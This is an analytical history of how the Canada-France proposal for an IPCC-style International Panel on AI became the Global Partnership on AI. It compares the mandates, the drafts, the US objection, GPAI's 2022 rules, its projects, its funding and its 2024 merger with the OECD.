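# From the International Panel on AI to the Global Partnership on AI: how the design changed between 2018 and 2020

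## The 2018 mandate and the climate panel it was compared with

Canada and France proposed the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) in 2018 to analyse artificial intelligence (AI) and guide policy on it. French leaders compared it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Governments launched the IPAI in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), whose experts ran projects on using AI in practice.

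To judge whether the change deprived the world of an authoritative scientific body on AI, we first need to know what Canada and France had planned in 2018. We start with the IPCC because France publicly presented it as the model.

### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme sponsor the IPCC, whose members are countries (194 in 2010). The "Panel" is a meeting of government representatives, and a separate group of scientists writes the reports. The IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) define its role as assessing the "scientific, technical and socio-economic information" on human-induced climate change, its possible impacts and the options for responding. The IPCC does no research of its own. Its reports should be neutral on policy, although they may deal with facts that bear on a particular policy.

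An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts and users of the science draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and participating organisations nominate experts, and the elected officers of the relevant working group choose the authors, aiming for a spread of views, regions and experience. More than 450 lead authors and 800 contributing authors, out of about 2,000 nominations, worked unpaid on the Fourth Assessment Report, according to the IPCC (2010).

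The authors rely as far as possible on peer-reviewed, internationally available literature. They may use other material, such as government reports or industry journals, but they have to check its quality first. Where opposing views each have serious scientific support, the authors must present both, with the arguments. They also use fixed terms for uncertainty. In the Fourth Assessment Report, these ranged from "very high" to "very low" for confidence in a statement, and from "virtually certain" to "very unlikely" for the probability of an outcome.

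The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2011) then set out two rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally over eight weeks. Governments and experts then comment on a revised draft for at least eight weeks, with each government sending one combined set of comments. Review editors, who had no part in writing the chapter, make sure that the authors properly consider the comments. After the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

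Only then do governments endorse the text. The procedures define three ways of doing so:

- **Acceptance** is for the full report. Governments do not go through it line by line, but their acceptance signifies that it gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of its subject.
- **Adoption** is endorsement section by section. Governments use it for the longer part of a synthesis report, which draws several reports together, and for the overview chapters of guides to counting greenhouse gas emissions.
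- **Approval** means that governments have discussed and agreed every line. They use it for the summary for policymakers, the short text written for officials.

At each of these steps, the Panel must make every effort to reach consensus. If it cannot, the IPCC principles require it to explain the differing views and to record them if anyone asks. A working group's conclusions become official IPCC views only after the Panel accepts them in a plenary meeting.

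Approval gives the summary political weight, because a government whose delegates have agreed to each sentence will find it awkward to later dismiss the findings as the opinion of some scientists. It also gives governments a say over the wording, but the approved summary has to be consistent with the full report, and the lead authors may be called on during the session to help make sure that it is.

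It is harder to say how much line-by-line government approval has achieved. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, argued for an AI panel of this kind soon after the Canadian and French announcement. In *AI & Global Governance*, Miailhe (2018) credited the IPCC with laying the foundation for the policies that culminated in the Paris Agreement. But the essay does not separate the effect of government approval from the effect of the science, so it is better evidence for the IPCC's overall influence than for the influence of the approval procedure.

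### The June 2018 statement

Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and French president Emmanuel Macron announced their plan on 7 June 2018, shortly before that year's G7 summit. Canada's innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, and France's research minister, Frédérique Vidal, signed the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government of Canada. The statement called for an "international study group" that could become a global point of reference for research results and good practice on AI.

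This is the closest that the two governments' joint texts of 2018 came to the IPCC. The group "must be able to work independently" and would analyse the "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" needed to understand developments in AI and the consequences of using it. The ministers did not mention the climate panel, but the IPCC's principles use almost the same three adjectives, which appear again in GPAI's rules.

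The study group's membership would also have differed from that of the IPCC, where governments meet in plenary and scientists write the reports. The group would have put government experts in the same body as experts from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent structure. The ministers did not say whom the group would be independent of, which is not obvious given that its members would have included government experts.

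They left the rest of the design to a task force, which was to recommend the group's scope and governance and report by the end of the year.

### The December 2018 mandate

The mandate was released at a G7 conference on AI in Montréal on 6 December 2018. The G7 partners selected all of the roughly 150 attendees, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Trudeau, Bains and France's secretary of state for digital affairs announced the mandate, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

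By now the study group was called a "panel", like the IPCC. In a later communiqué, the French government called it the Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle, or G2IA. This also resembles the IPCC's name, which includes "groupe d'experts" in French. In both languages, however, the new body was "international", while the climate panel is "intergovernmental".

The text of the mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, is short enough to take clause by clause.

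The panel's mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", by which Canada and France meant AI that puts people first and respects human rights and diversity, while also serving innovation and growth. It would also help scientists, companies, civil society, international organisations and governments work together across borders. The IPCC assesses what researchers know and stays neutral on policy, whereas the IPAI would start from a policy goal, the adoption of this kind of AI, and help countries reach it.

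The panel would "conduct analysis" to guide AI policy and responsible adoption. It would draw on the expertise of scientists, industry, civil society and governments, and let them share analysis and foresight. Canada and France did not specify that the analysis should rest on published research, and they did not repeat the June wording about independence.

The panel would produce "reports and assessments, at the request of its members". Of the mandate's clauses, this one looks most like the IPCC, whose reports also begin with a decision by governments. But Canada and France did not define "member" or set out what should happen between a request and a finished report.

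The International Panel on AI would set up "working group(s) or other multistakeholder mechanisms" to, "among other things, share information". The IPCC's working groups have a much more specific task, which is usually to produce one volume each of an assessment report.

**Other organisations.** The panel would follow AI work in the G7, the G20, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the UN and individual countries, look for gaps in that work and improve coordination. The mandate's background section also says the panel would convene international AI initiatives, which was not in the June plan. None of these tasks requires the panel to reach a scientific judgment.

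To cover AI "in a global and comprehensive manner", the panel would consider six perspectives: scientific and technological advances, economic transformation, human rights, society as a whole, geopolitics and cultural diversity.

Canada and France gave eight examples of what the panel might work on: access to data, privacy, trust, adoption, the future of work, law and governance, human rights, and equity. None of them is about what AI systems can do or how fast they are improving, the sort of question a scientific assessment would normally begin with. The two governments expected to refine the panel's areas of work as the field matured.

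### What the sponsors said about it

Nothing in the mandate linked the panel to the IPCC. The comparison came from French officials, who had been making it for some time. Miailhe traced the proposal to March 2018, when Macron presented France's national AI strategy.

Macron made the comparison most plainly on 12 November, less than four weeks before the Montréal conference, in a speech to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting held that year in Paris. In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2018) promised to lead a project to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence". The new body would have a large scope and would work with leading scientists, innovators and civil society. The OECD would help it to follow innovation, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, would support it on ethics. He said there could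 be no genuine "artificial intelligence IPCC" without ethical reflection.

Macron was drawing on the climate panel's reputation, and perhaps its idea of bringing the world's experts together. But the speech does not mention reviewing the literature, reaching consensus or having governments approve a summary. He wanted a structure for thinking about a revolution that "goes beyond states alone", whereas in the IPCC states have final approval of every report.

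Later that month the French government repeated the comparison in a press kit with a foreword by Vidal and Mounir Mahjoubi, the secretary of state for digital affairs. The kit, the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), lists "un GIEC de l'IA" among the national strategy's priorities (GIEC is the French acronym for the IPCC). It describes this as independent worldwide expertise that could inform democratic debate and keep watch over ethical questions. Two pages later, it calls the same project an international study group to reflect on ethical, technological and scientific issues. It does not explain how the group would work under either description.

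People at the time still took the comparison seriously. Miailhe, writing two weeks after the conference, described the IPAI as "modelled on the IPCC" and hoped it would build a solid base of facts against which to measure progress. Miailhe also expected some trouble in transferring the model. Critics had found the IPCC's handling of uncertainty imprecise, and much writing on AI appears outside peer-reviewed journals, ranging from sound reports to scaremongering. An AI panel would therefore need stricter rules than the IPCC's for such material, but the mandate has no rules for it at all.

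Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the IPCC was the wrong model for AI. In *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*, Chivot (2018) reported that France was using the Montréal conference to recruit other countries to the proposed panel. In Chivot's view, an IPCC may suit climate science, where there is an objective truth to find, but it could not settle ethical questions about AI or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept for the sake of technical progress. Chivot wanted the G7 to help research laboratories collaborate instead.

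This objection goes too far as an argument against any scientific panel on AI. The IPCC sets out the evidence on climate change, including its impacts and possible responses, and leaves value questions and the choice of response to governments. An AI panel could have done the same for, say, the effect of automation on jobs. The objection is stronger against the mandate Canada and France wrote, because they gave the panel a value-laden mission and no rule of policy neutrality.

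Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* kept to the mandate. It described the panel as a platform for discussing responsible AI and did not mention the IPCC.

### What the mandate leaves out

The table sets the IPCC's rules next to the two texts of 2018.

| | IPCC | June 2018 statement | December 2018 mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess existing research, neutral on policy | Analyse information on AI and its consequences, independently | Analyse AI to guide policy and responsible adoption |
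| Decision to write a report | Governments in plenary | Not stated | Members, by request |
| Drafting | Experts chosen mainly from nominations | Government, science, industry and civil society experts | Not stated |
| Review | Experts first, then governments and experts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Endorsement | Governments accept, adopt or approve | Not stated | Not stated |
| Disagreement | Seek consensus, explain differing views | Not stated | Not stated |
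| Timing | Regular intervals | Not stated | Not stated |

These gaps do not prove that Canada and France had decided against an IPCC-style procedure. Founding texts are often short, and the IPCC amended its procedures five times between 2003 and 2011. If the mandate had left out only procedure, it would be fair to assume the details would come later.

To become an IPCC, the two governments' panel would have needed a different mission as well as review rules. Its mission was to promote responsible adoption of AI, and much of its work was to share information and coordinate other bodies. The idea of a consensus panel appeared mainly in speeches and press material, and the only clear sign of it in the mandate is the word "assessments". The mandate contained no assessment procedure, so officials had none to keep or remove when they drafted fuller terms of reference in 2019 (the document that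 sets a body's mission, outputs, membership and decision rules).

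## The 2019 drafts, the American objection and the new name

On 16 May 2019, Canada and France published a draft declaration for the IPAI and announced how they planned to organise the panel. They now had committees in mind, a list of topics for reports, and a promise they wanted governments to make about the panel's conclusions.

### The drafts of May 2019

Countries would join by making the commitments in the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. They would commit to take part under the panel's terms of reference and to help make it a "global point of reference" on AI research and good practice. The quoted phrase comes from the June 2018 statement.

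Most of the declaration is a list of ten shared values, which countries would also uphold in their own "development, use and adoption of AI". Countries would promote human rights, economic growth and the free market, encourage investment in open datasets and open source software, and try to close digital divides. Canada and France accepted that these values might conflict and left countries to set priorities among them. Only the tenth value, international scientific collaboration, dealt directly with research. Countries would review the declaration and the panel's governance within three years of the launch.

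The committees appear in the French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet headed "draft for discussion". An annual high-level meeting would give the panel strategic direction. A steering committee of representatives from states, industry, science and civil society would meet two or three times a year to oversee the panel. A secretariat and working groups, on topics such as governance, innovation and development, would sit below the committee. All the experts would gather once a year in a Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary.

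The panel would "adopt reports on AI developments" and on issues such as privacy, trust and the future of work, and participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" its observations and conclusions. The French version, the French government's *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, has "soutenir" (to support) in place of "advance". Under either wording, governments would have committed to more than they do in the IPCC, where a government that accepts a report does not promise to act on its findings.

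The fact sheet gives almost as little procedural detail as the 2018 mandate. It has no rules for choosing authors or reviewing drafts, and it doesn't define "adopt". The plenary would meet once a year "to produce report". Review alone takes the IPCC months, so a yearly conference could have produced a comparable report only if the working groups had written and checked most of it beforehand. The two clauses might still have become the basis of an assessment body if review rules had been added, although a country wary of international rules on AI would not have liked the promise to advance that body's conclusions.

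### Biarritz and Paris

The United States took part in the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 15 May, where Canada and France presented their plan. The G7's *Chair's Summary* lists Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union as having expressed interest, but not the United States. According to the Government of Canada, talks were to continue until the G7 summit at Biarritz in August, where Canada and France planned to launch the panel formally.

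The launch did not happen. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), dated 26 August, the leaders of all seven countries, including the United States, only "acknowledge" an initiative proposed by Canada and France, "as well as other related initiatives". In the French text they "take note" of it ("prenons note"), which is weaker. Both versions call the initiative the Global Partnership on AI without explaining the new name.

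Later accounts gave the summit a larger role than this in creating the partnership. In *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, Byrd (2020) wrote that Trudeau and Macron "established" the partnership there. The OECD (2020) wrote that France and Canada "officially proposed" it, which fits the leaders' text better.

Canada and France went ahead with their own parts of the project. Byrd reported that on 6 September Canada and Quebec announced a centre of expertise in Montréal, with C$10 million over five years from the federal government and C$5 million from the province. At the Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris at the end of October, Macron announced a second centre in Paris, led by the French computer science institute Inria, and a secretariat at the OECD. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding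 Members* includes Macron's announcement in its timeline.

People at the forum had different ideas of what GPAI would produce. Macron said its goal was to "foster debate and hopefully reach a consensus on key issues". KDD Lab's *Global Forum on AI for Humanity* describes a programme in which experts would discuss "projects, studies and social experiments" that could build up shared knowledge. The German AI research institute DFKI expected position papers. Its *Responsible development of KI* (2019) lists three points that participants agreed to put in the first one: a human-centred approach based on human rights, growth and innovation through AI, and the protection of democratic values. All three are near copies of values in the May declaration. A paper on them would have been a statement of principles, which experts could have written without reviewing any research.

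By November the structure was fairly settled, but it was still unclear which countries would join. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) described a ruling council that included ministers; a steering committee; the experts' plenary; and four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. French and Canadian officials had done most of the negotiating. Japan had expressed interest in May, but its vice minister for innovation policy, Koichi Akaishi, now said it was "not yet" taking part because "the idea is not so clear for us at the moment".

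### The American objection

Simonite (2020) reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that Japan supported the plan by January 2020, which left the United States as the only G7 country outside it. The other six were holding talks every two weeks with several other countries and hoped to launch GPAI early that year.

Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, gave WIRED two reasons for staying out. The first was that the group "could be too heavy-handed", and she said it would be unethical to "squash down" AI so far that people would not want to use it. The second was that the group seemed likely to duplicate the OECD's work. The OECD already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed and that Parker did not find too restrictive.

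The first reason was hard to reconcile with GPAI's limited powers. Its advice would not bind governments and it could not regulate companies, as WIRED pointed out. But the May draft would have had countries promise to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions, and a government can feel pressure from advice it has no legal duty to follow. The complaint about duplication was stronger. France and Canada answered that the OECD would partly support GPAI, and that they had designed it to complement the OECD's AI work.

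Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, had raised the matter with Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, in Washington in December. O told WIRED that without common rules, a "Chinese model" of using AI to control the population could spread to Western countries.

Kratsios made a similar argument when the United States, which held the G7 presidency in 2020, changed its mind five months later. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), first published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 27 May, he accused authoritarian regimes of twisting AI to violate rights and announced that G7 ministers would agree the next day to launch GPAI. In *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China*, he admitted to Chafkin (2020) that the administration had generally been sceptical of multilateral agreements, but said this one mattered as a check on China.

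*US Joins International AI Panel*, an Associated Press report in Manufacturing Business Technology, says the United States originally objected because it feared that too much focus on regulation would hamper innovation. Kratsios said that negotiations over the previous year and changes to the group's scope had led the United States to join, and that American officials had pushed to establish that the group would "not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

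It is hard to tell which of the two reasons mattered more. A government reversing its position has an incentive to stress the concessions it won, and Kratsios did not list any clauses. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) suggests that officials feared China would gain too much influence in the group if the United States stayed away. This seems to be a misreading, because China was not a member and the Chinese influence that Kratsios complained about was over facial recognition standards at the UN.

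### What had changed by the launch

Fifteen founding members launched GPAI on 15 June 2020: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In their joint statement (Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, 2020), they promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting research and "applied activities". The centres would help experts with "practical projects", and in the short term the experts would look at how AI could help with COVID-19.

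| | Drafts, May 2019 | Plan, November 2019 | Launch, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political direction | Annual high-level meeting | Council including ministers | Council |
| Steering committee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experts' plenary | Yearly, to produce a report | Yes | Yearly |
| Working groups | Three examples | Four themes | The same four themes |
| Secretariat | Host not stated | OECD | OECD |
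| Centres of expertise | None mentioned | Montréal and Paris | Montréal and Paris |
| Output | Reports on AI developments and issues | Monitoring and debate on AI policy | Research and practical projects |
| Values | Ten of its own | Not stated | OECD AI Principles |

Most of the committees were in the drafts of May 2019, and everything else in the structure was in place by November, while the United States was still refusing to join, so the committees were not an American addition. The United States may have influenced the choice of the OECD as host, since it wanted GPAI to stay close to the OECD's work. Canada and France came up with the idea of the centres and set them up in their own countries.

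The American influence is easier to see in the values. The founding members dropped the ten values of the draft declaration and referred instead to the OECD's principles, which Parker had praised in January. *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, says the United States suggested them as GPAI's foundation. Bloomberg reported at the time that GPAI would ask its members to follow them, as quoted in ETCentric's *U.S. Joins Global Partnership on AI to Check China’s Power*. But the joint statement still includes the language about "human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth", which the Associated Press had linked to the approach the United States opposed. American leaders had already accepted those words at Biarritz.

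GPAI's planned output changed most. In their launch statement, the founding members did not mention adopting reports or promise to advance GPAI's conclusions. These omissions would be weak evidence by themselves, because a launch statement is short, but the OECD's descriptions of GPAI changed in the same direction. In 2019 the OECD expected GPAI to inform policy debates with "long-term reflection from the scientific community", as quoted by Global Government Forum. At the launch, the OECD wrote that GPAI's experts would "conduct research and pilot projects".

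It is less clear how much of this was due to the United States. Kratsios's account is consistent with the removal of the promise to advance conclusions and with a clause in GPAI's rules against developing norms. But the Paris forum had projects on its agenda seven months before the United States joined. According to Brookings, some large European countries, as well as the United States, insisted from the outset that governments should make AI policy and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. If that is right, other members also wanted what the Americans were pushing for.

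### The new name

Brookings also says that the name changed from IPAI to GPAI because of US membership, as the Trump administration "did not want any association with the IPCC and climate change".

This cannot be right, because Canada and France were still using the old name on 16 May 2019, and the G7 leaders used the new one on 26 August, nine months before the United States joined. Brookings also misdates the two countries' G7 presidencies, giving 2017 for Canada and 2018 for France instead of 2018 and 2019.

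Canada and France may still have changed the name to win over the United States. They were seeking the support of every G7 leader that summer, and the new name no longer resembled the climate panel's in English or French. In the French text from Biarritz, "Partenariat mondial sur l'IA" replaced "groupe d'experts".

However, Brookings appears to be the only source for this motive. Simonite mentioned both the IPCC model and the new name in January 2020 but did not connect them. Parker and Kratsios did not mention the climate panel in their public explanations, although they might have raised such an objection privately. The sponsors may also have chosen "partnership" because it described the body's planned work better than "panel" did, since much of that work was to bring governments, experts and existing initiatives together. If they did mean the new name as a concession to Washington, it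 was not enough, because four months after Biarritz, Parker was still objecting to what the body would do.

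## How GPAI's rules and projects worked

GPAI's member governments approved revised rules, the *Terms of Reference* (2022), in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. GPAI had been running for more than two years by then, so a clause in this version is evidence of what governments intended in 2020 only if an older document has the same wording. The table compares the 2022 rules with the IPCC's and with the two earlier designs.

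| | IPCC | 2018 mandate | May 2019 draft | GPAI, 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | Assessments of existing research | Reports and assessments | Reports on AI developments and issues | Applied projects, leading to reports, tools or datasets |
| Who chooses topics | Governments in plenary | Members, by request | Not stated, but a high-level meeting gives direction | Experts propose projects, governments approve them |
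| Who approves the text | Governments | Not stated | The panel "adopts" it, procedure not stated | The experts leading the project |
| Whose view it states | The IPCC's, once the Panel accepts it | Not stated | The panel's | The named experts' |
| What governments promise to do with it | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | "Consider and advance" its conclusions | Welcome and discuss it |

The biggest difference is that governments endorse the IPCC's reports, while a GPAI report remained the work of the experts who signed it. The 2022 rules also contain nothing like the 2019 promise to advance the body's conclusions.

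### A sentence from the climate panel

Paragraph 5 of the 2022 rules, on GPAI's work programme, combines wording from three stages of the body's history. It starts by stating that GPAI "undertakes applied projects on AI", which was not in the 2018 mandate. It then uses a phrase from that mandate about a mechanism for sharing "multidisciplinary analysis, foresight and coordination".

The third part, also absent from the mandate, comes almost word for word from the IPCC's statement of its own role. The IPCC assesses "scientific, technical and socio-economic" information "on a comprehensive, objective, open and transparent basis", and according to paragraph 5, so does GPAI. Both sentences end with options for "adaptation and mitigation", a standard pair of terms in climate policy that is much less common in writing about AI.

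GPAI's drafters made one important change to the IPCC's wording by adding a policy goal. The IPCC's information has to be relevant to understanding climate change, its impacts and the possible responses. GPAI's has to be relevant to the effects of AI, to "encouraging its responsible development" and to ways of adapting to problems or reducing them. The added phrase leaves GPAI's sentence slightly ungrammatical. The drafters also left out the rules that make the IPCC's assessments credible. The IPCC's next two sentences call for neutrality on policy and describe review by experts and governments as essential.

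Most of paragraph 5 is older than the 2022 revision. The Responsible AI working group's co-chairs used the wording on applied projects and shared analysis in November 2020, in GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). The IPCC sentence appears a year later in GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), with the working groups responsible for the assessing. The Trump administration left office in January 2021, so it is uncertain whether it ever agreed to that sentence.

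The 2022 rules allowed projects to assess existing work. A project could consist of "consolidating and assessing existing information, research, analysis, and good practices". The Multistakeholder Experts Group, which brought all GPAI's experts together, also had to write an annual report that included AI developments and trends. This report was the closest GPAI came to a regular assessment, but its main purpose was to summarise the working groups' projects, and the rules did not specify how to select literature, handle disagreement or express uncertainty.

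### The clause against norms and policy

Under paragraph 7, GPAI "focuses on the application of AI" and on putting the OECD AI Principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". It does not work on national defence.

Backovsky and Bryson write in *Going Nuclear?* that the Trump administration demanded this clause. Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, had inside knowledge as one of GPAI's first experts, nominated by Germany. Their account also fits Kratsios's public statements in 2020. However, the text they quote matches the 2022 revision, so it does not establish the exact wording the Americans obtained.

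Backovsky and Bryson write that people first understood the clause to mean only that GPAI would have no powers like those of the European Union, whose members must turn its decisions into national law. For at least the first three years, they say, GPAI's steering committee took it to mean that experts could not study AI governance, in the broad sense, at all. Observers at the UN and elsewhere were astonished, because they had thought governance was GPAI's main purpose.

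If this account is correct, the committee's reading went well beyond the text. Experts can compare how countries regulate AI and report what is known about the results without drawing up norms. The IPCC does something similar when it assesses options for climate policy.

### From proposal to publication under the 2022 rules

Each year GPAI's ministers approved a set of themes proposed by the country due to chair the Council next. The experts could also suggest themes. Working groups then proposed projects to the Steering Committee, which combined them into a single work plan. The committee had to consult a working group before changing that group's proposal.

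The Steering Committee had six government seats and six expert seats. If anyone objected to a decision, it needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes when all twelve members were present, so neither the governments nor the experts could win a vote alone. But the work plan then went to the Executive Council, where only governments could vote, and no project could start without the Council's approval.

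After approval, the experts had much more control. The working group chose at least three of its members as project leads, who could bring in outside people or organisations by unanimous agreement. The group had to send working drafts or progress reports to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council, which could comment on them. The Multistakeholder Experts Group reviewed the output before it went to the Council. But the final text needed approval only from the project leads, all of whom had to agree. The published version had to name the experts who had approved it and carry a disclaimer identifying whose views it contained.

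At the end, ministers were to hold a meeting that "welcomes and discusses" the result. They could also issue statements or recommendations based on it "when appropriate". Governments could therefore put their authority behind a finding, but they did not have to do so or explain why they had not.

This procedure prevented governments from weakening a project's conclusions line by line, though they could refuse to let the project begin. Experts also did not have to wait for 29 countries to agree on the wording. But a report approved by three people had little claim to represent a field, and a minister who disliked it could correctly say that it was the opinion of a few experts.

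GPAI's expert community was also small compared with the IPCC's. The 2022 rules capped it at six experts per member, or 174 experts for the 29 members GPAI had by 2023. Each member could nominate three, or 87 in all, which left at least 87 places for experts who put themselves forward. In principle, three project leads could have published a report that the other 171 experts disagreed with, although those experts would have had a chance to review it first.

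### A project from 2020

The Responsible AI working group's first study is an example of a GPAI project from before the 2022 revision. The group had 30 members in November 2020, nearly two-thirds of them academics. Its co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Montréal AI institute Mila, and Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher at Sorbonne University.

The members agreed on the study at their second meeting, on 25 August. They wanted to find out what other organisations were already doing about responsible AI so that GPAI would not repeat it. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work on Responsible AI* (Bengio and Chatila, 2020) invited outside bidders to help catalogue existing initiatives, analyse the promising ones and recommend new ones. The deadline was 20 September.

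A committee of nine volunteers from the working group, separate from GPAI's main Steering Committee, chose The Future Society, Miailhe's think tank, from nine bids on 28 September. Miailhe, who had hoped in 2018 for a panel modelled on the IPCC, became the study's research director. The team presented a draft to the working group on 27 October, held three sessions to discuss it and submitted the final version on 23 November. The study took eight weeks from the choice of contractor, about as long as the IPCC normally gives outside experts to comment on a first draft.

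The result was The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* (2020). It catalogues 214 initiatives, sorted into ethical frameworks, governance mechanisms and projects using AI for social good. The team analysed 30 of them in more depth, including the OECD AI Principles, New Zealand's charter for government algorithms and a project called Open Kinyarwanda. For each one, the team considered how far it could help GPAI reach its goals, how effective it was, whether it could spread to other regions and sectors, and how representative it was of different groups.

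The study was useful preparation for a new organisation, but it covered what institutions were doing about AI rather than what researchers knew about AI's abilities or effects. The Future Society did not intend the catalogue to be comprehensive, and built on several similar published inventories.

The Future Society was only partly independent of the working group, although Bengio and Chatila wrote in the foreword that it had "acted independently from the working group". By GPAI's own account, the volunteers' committee supervised the work and met twice in November to debate the final recommendations. Working group members and others left more than 400 comments on the drafts. The result was closer to a joint product than to independent advice. This is no criticism of the content, but it makes it harder to say whose conclusions these were.

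One of the nine recommendations came close to the IPCC idea. The Future Society proposed small committees that would advise GPAI governments on pressing issues, with advice reflecting "the interdisciplinary scientific consensus". The working group accepted the committees, but in its own report it left out the part about consensus and gave the committees more practical tasks, such as finding ways to use AI against climate change or to support open drug discovery.

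The Responsible AI working group planned five committees: drug discovery, climate, education, social media, and a general one on governance, which might have studied how to certify and audit AI systems. After discussions with GPAI's Steering Committee and Council, the group prioritized climate and social media in 2021, according to the *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021). Drug discovery went ahead jointly with a subgroup on pandemics.

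The priorities did not include the general governance committee, which is consistent with Backovsky and Bryson's claim about the steering committee. But they did not include education either, and GPAI did not give its reasons in that report. The social media project was explicitly about governance, and the climate project produced a roadmap advising governments to consider climate in AI regulation and public procurement. If the steering committee treated governance as off limits, it made exceptions for particular uses of AI.

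The social media project also shows that an applied project could examine evidence seriously. Its experts reviewed studies of whether recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, push people towards harmful content. Some studies found significant harm, some a small effect and some none. The experts thought the findings differed partly because outside researchers could not run the experiments needed to test cause and effect, in which a platform gives different groups of users different versions of its algorithm. They recommended that governments work with companies on such experiments, and New Zealand's government invited one company to take part.

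After reviewing the studies, GPAI's experts proposed a way of getting better data and tried to arrange a first trial. This is an advantage of the project model, since an IPCC-style body might have stopped at the review. But the review had only the experts' own authority behind it. The working group's 2021 report carries a disclaimer that it "reflects the personal opinions of GPAI experts".

### Experts, centres and money

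GPAI did not pay its experts. In 2021 it expected them to spend six to eight hours a month on working group meetings, or nine to twelve working days a year, and to find their own funding for travel. IPCC authors are also unpaid, so lack of pay alone does not explain why the two bodies worked so differently. But IPCC authors join a report whose outline governments have already agreed, while GPAI's experts first had to decide what to work on.

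Backovsky and Bryson write that many of GPAI's experts found the process deeply frustrating. GPAI told them to pick their own problems and write proposals, and the steering committee then chose among these "entirely opaquely". At first it was unclear what a project should produce, but projects usually ended up producing a report. A few people received a disproportionate share of the limited resources. In most countries the experts had little contact with the governments that had nominated them, and at the first two annual meetings they mostly sat in the audience. Backovsky and Bryson thought that the 2022 meeting in Tokyo was better in this respect, and that some of the experts' work was excellent.

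In GPAI's 2021 description of its own procedure, by contrast, the Council and Steering Committee directed the working groups' topics. Both accounts may be accurate, since governments could set broad themes and still leave experts unsure which questions they wanted answered. *Going Nuclear?* is partly one participant's view, and some of it rests on conversations with people who cannot be named. But the experts' chair also seems to have felt some distance from governments. Introducing the experts' annual report for 2022, the chair called it critical that members and experts use the report to "solidify a meaningful partnership".

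Member governments also grew frustrated. The Montréal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, as Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported in June 2020. According to Brookings, this arrangement gave two countries control of all the substantive work and left other members with little sense of ownership.

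The 2022 rules give the centres a more modest role, "operational and administrative assistance". Administration can still bring considerable influence. The centres could accept money for projects and hire contractors, and The Future Society delivered its 2020 study to the Montréal centre. But the revised rules allowed other countries to support particular projects through their own national AI institutes, and Japan later set up a third centre in Tokyo.

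The two-centre structure also made GPAI hard to fund. According to Brookings, governments find it almost impossible to give money to another government's institute, and GPAI had attracted members by telling them that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff kept leaving because the budget was uncertain.

By 2024 each member was due to contribute €54,000 a year to the secretariat, or about €1.6 million in total if all 29 had paid in full. Brookings estimates that a new international AI body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI may not have been very far below this if its funding included what Canada, Quebec and France spent on their centres. But the secretariat could not count on the centres' money, and projects depended on separate contributions. The 2022 rules provided for a common project fund, but only once governments had agreed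 how to run it. They also let a single member block a project's collaboration with an outside partner if it involved significant funding or other support.

### The merger with the OECD's AI work

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023, so governments had to reconsider the whole arrangement. GPAI's members spent part of that year negotiating a replacement but failed, and they extended the hosting arrangement by six months. A group that initially had 18 members then worked out two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's own AI programme and keep the GPAI name.

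The Executive Council chose the merger in March 2024 and on 26 June approved the details, which are set out in a concept note by the secretariat (GPAI, 2024). It took effect in July. All OECD and GPAI countries became equal members, and the OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat. Members that do not contribute to that budget pay a fee, initially €20,000 a year. Canada, France and Japan continue to fund their own centres.

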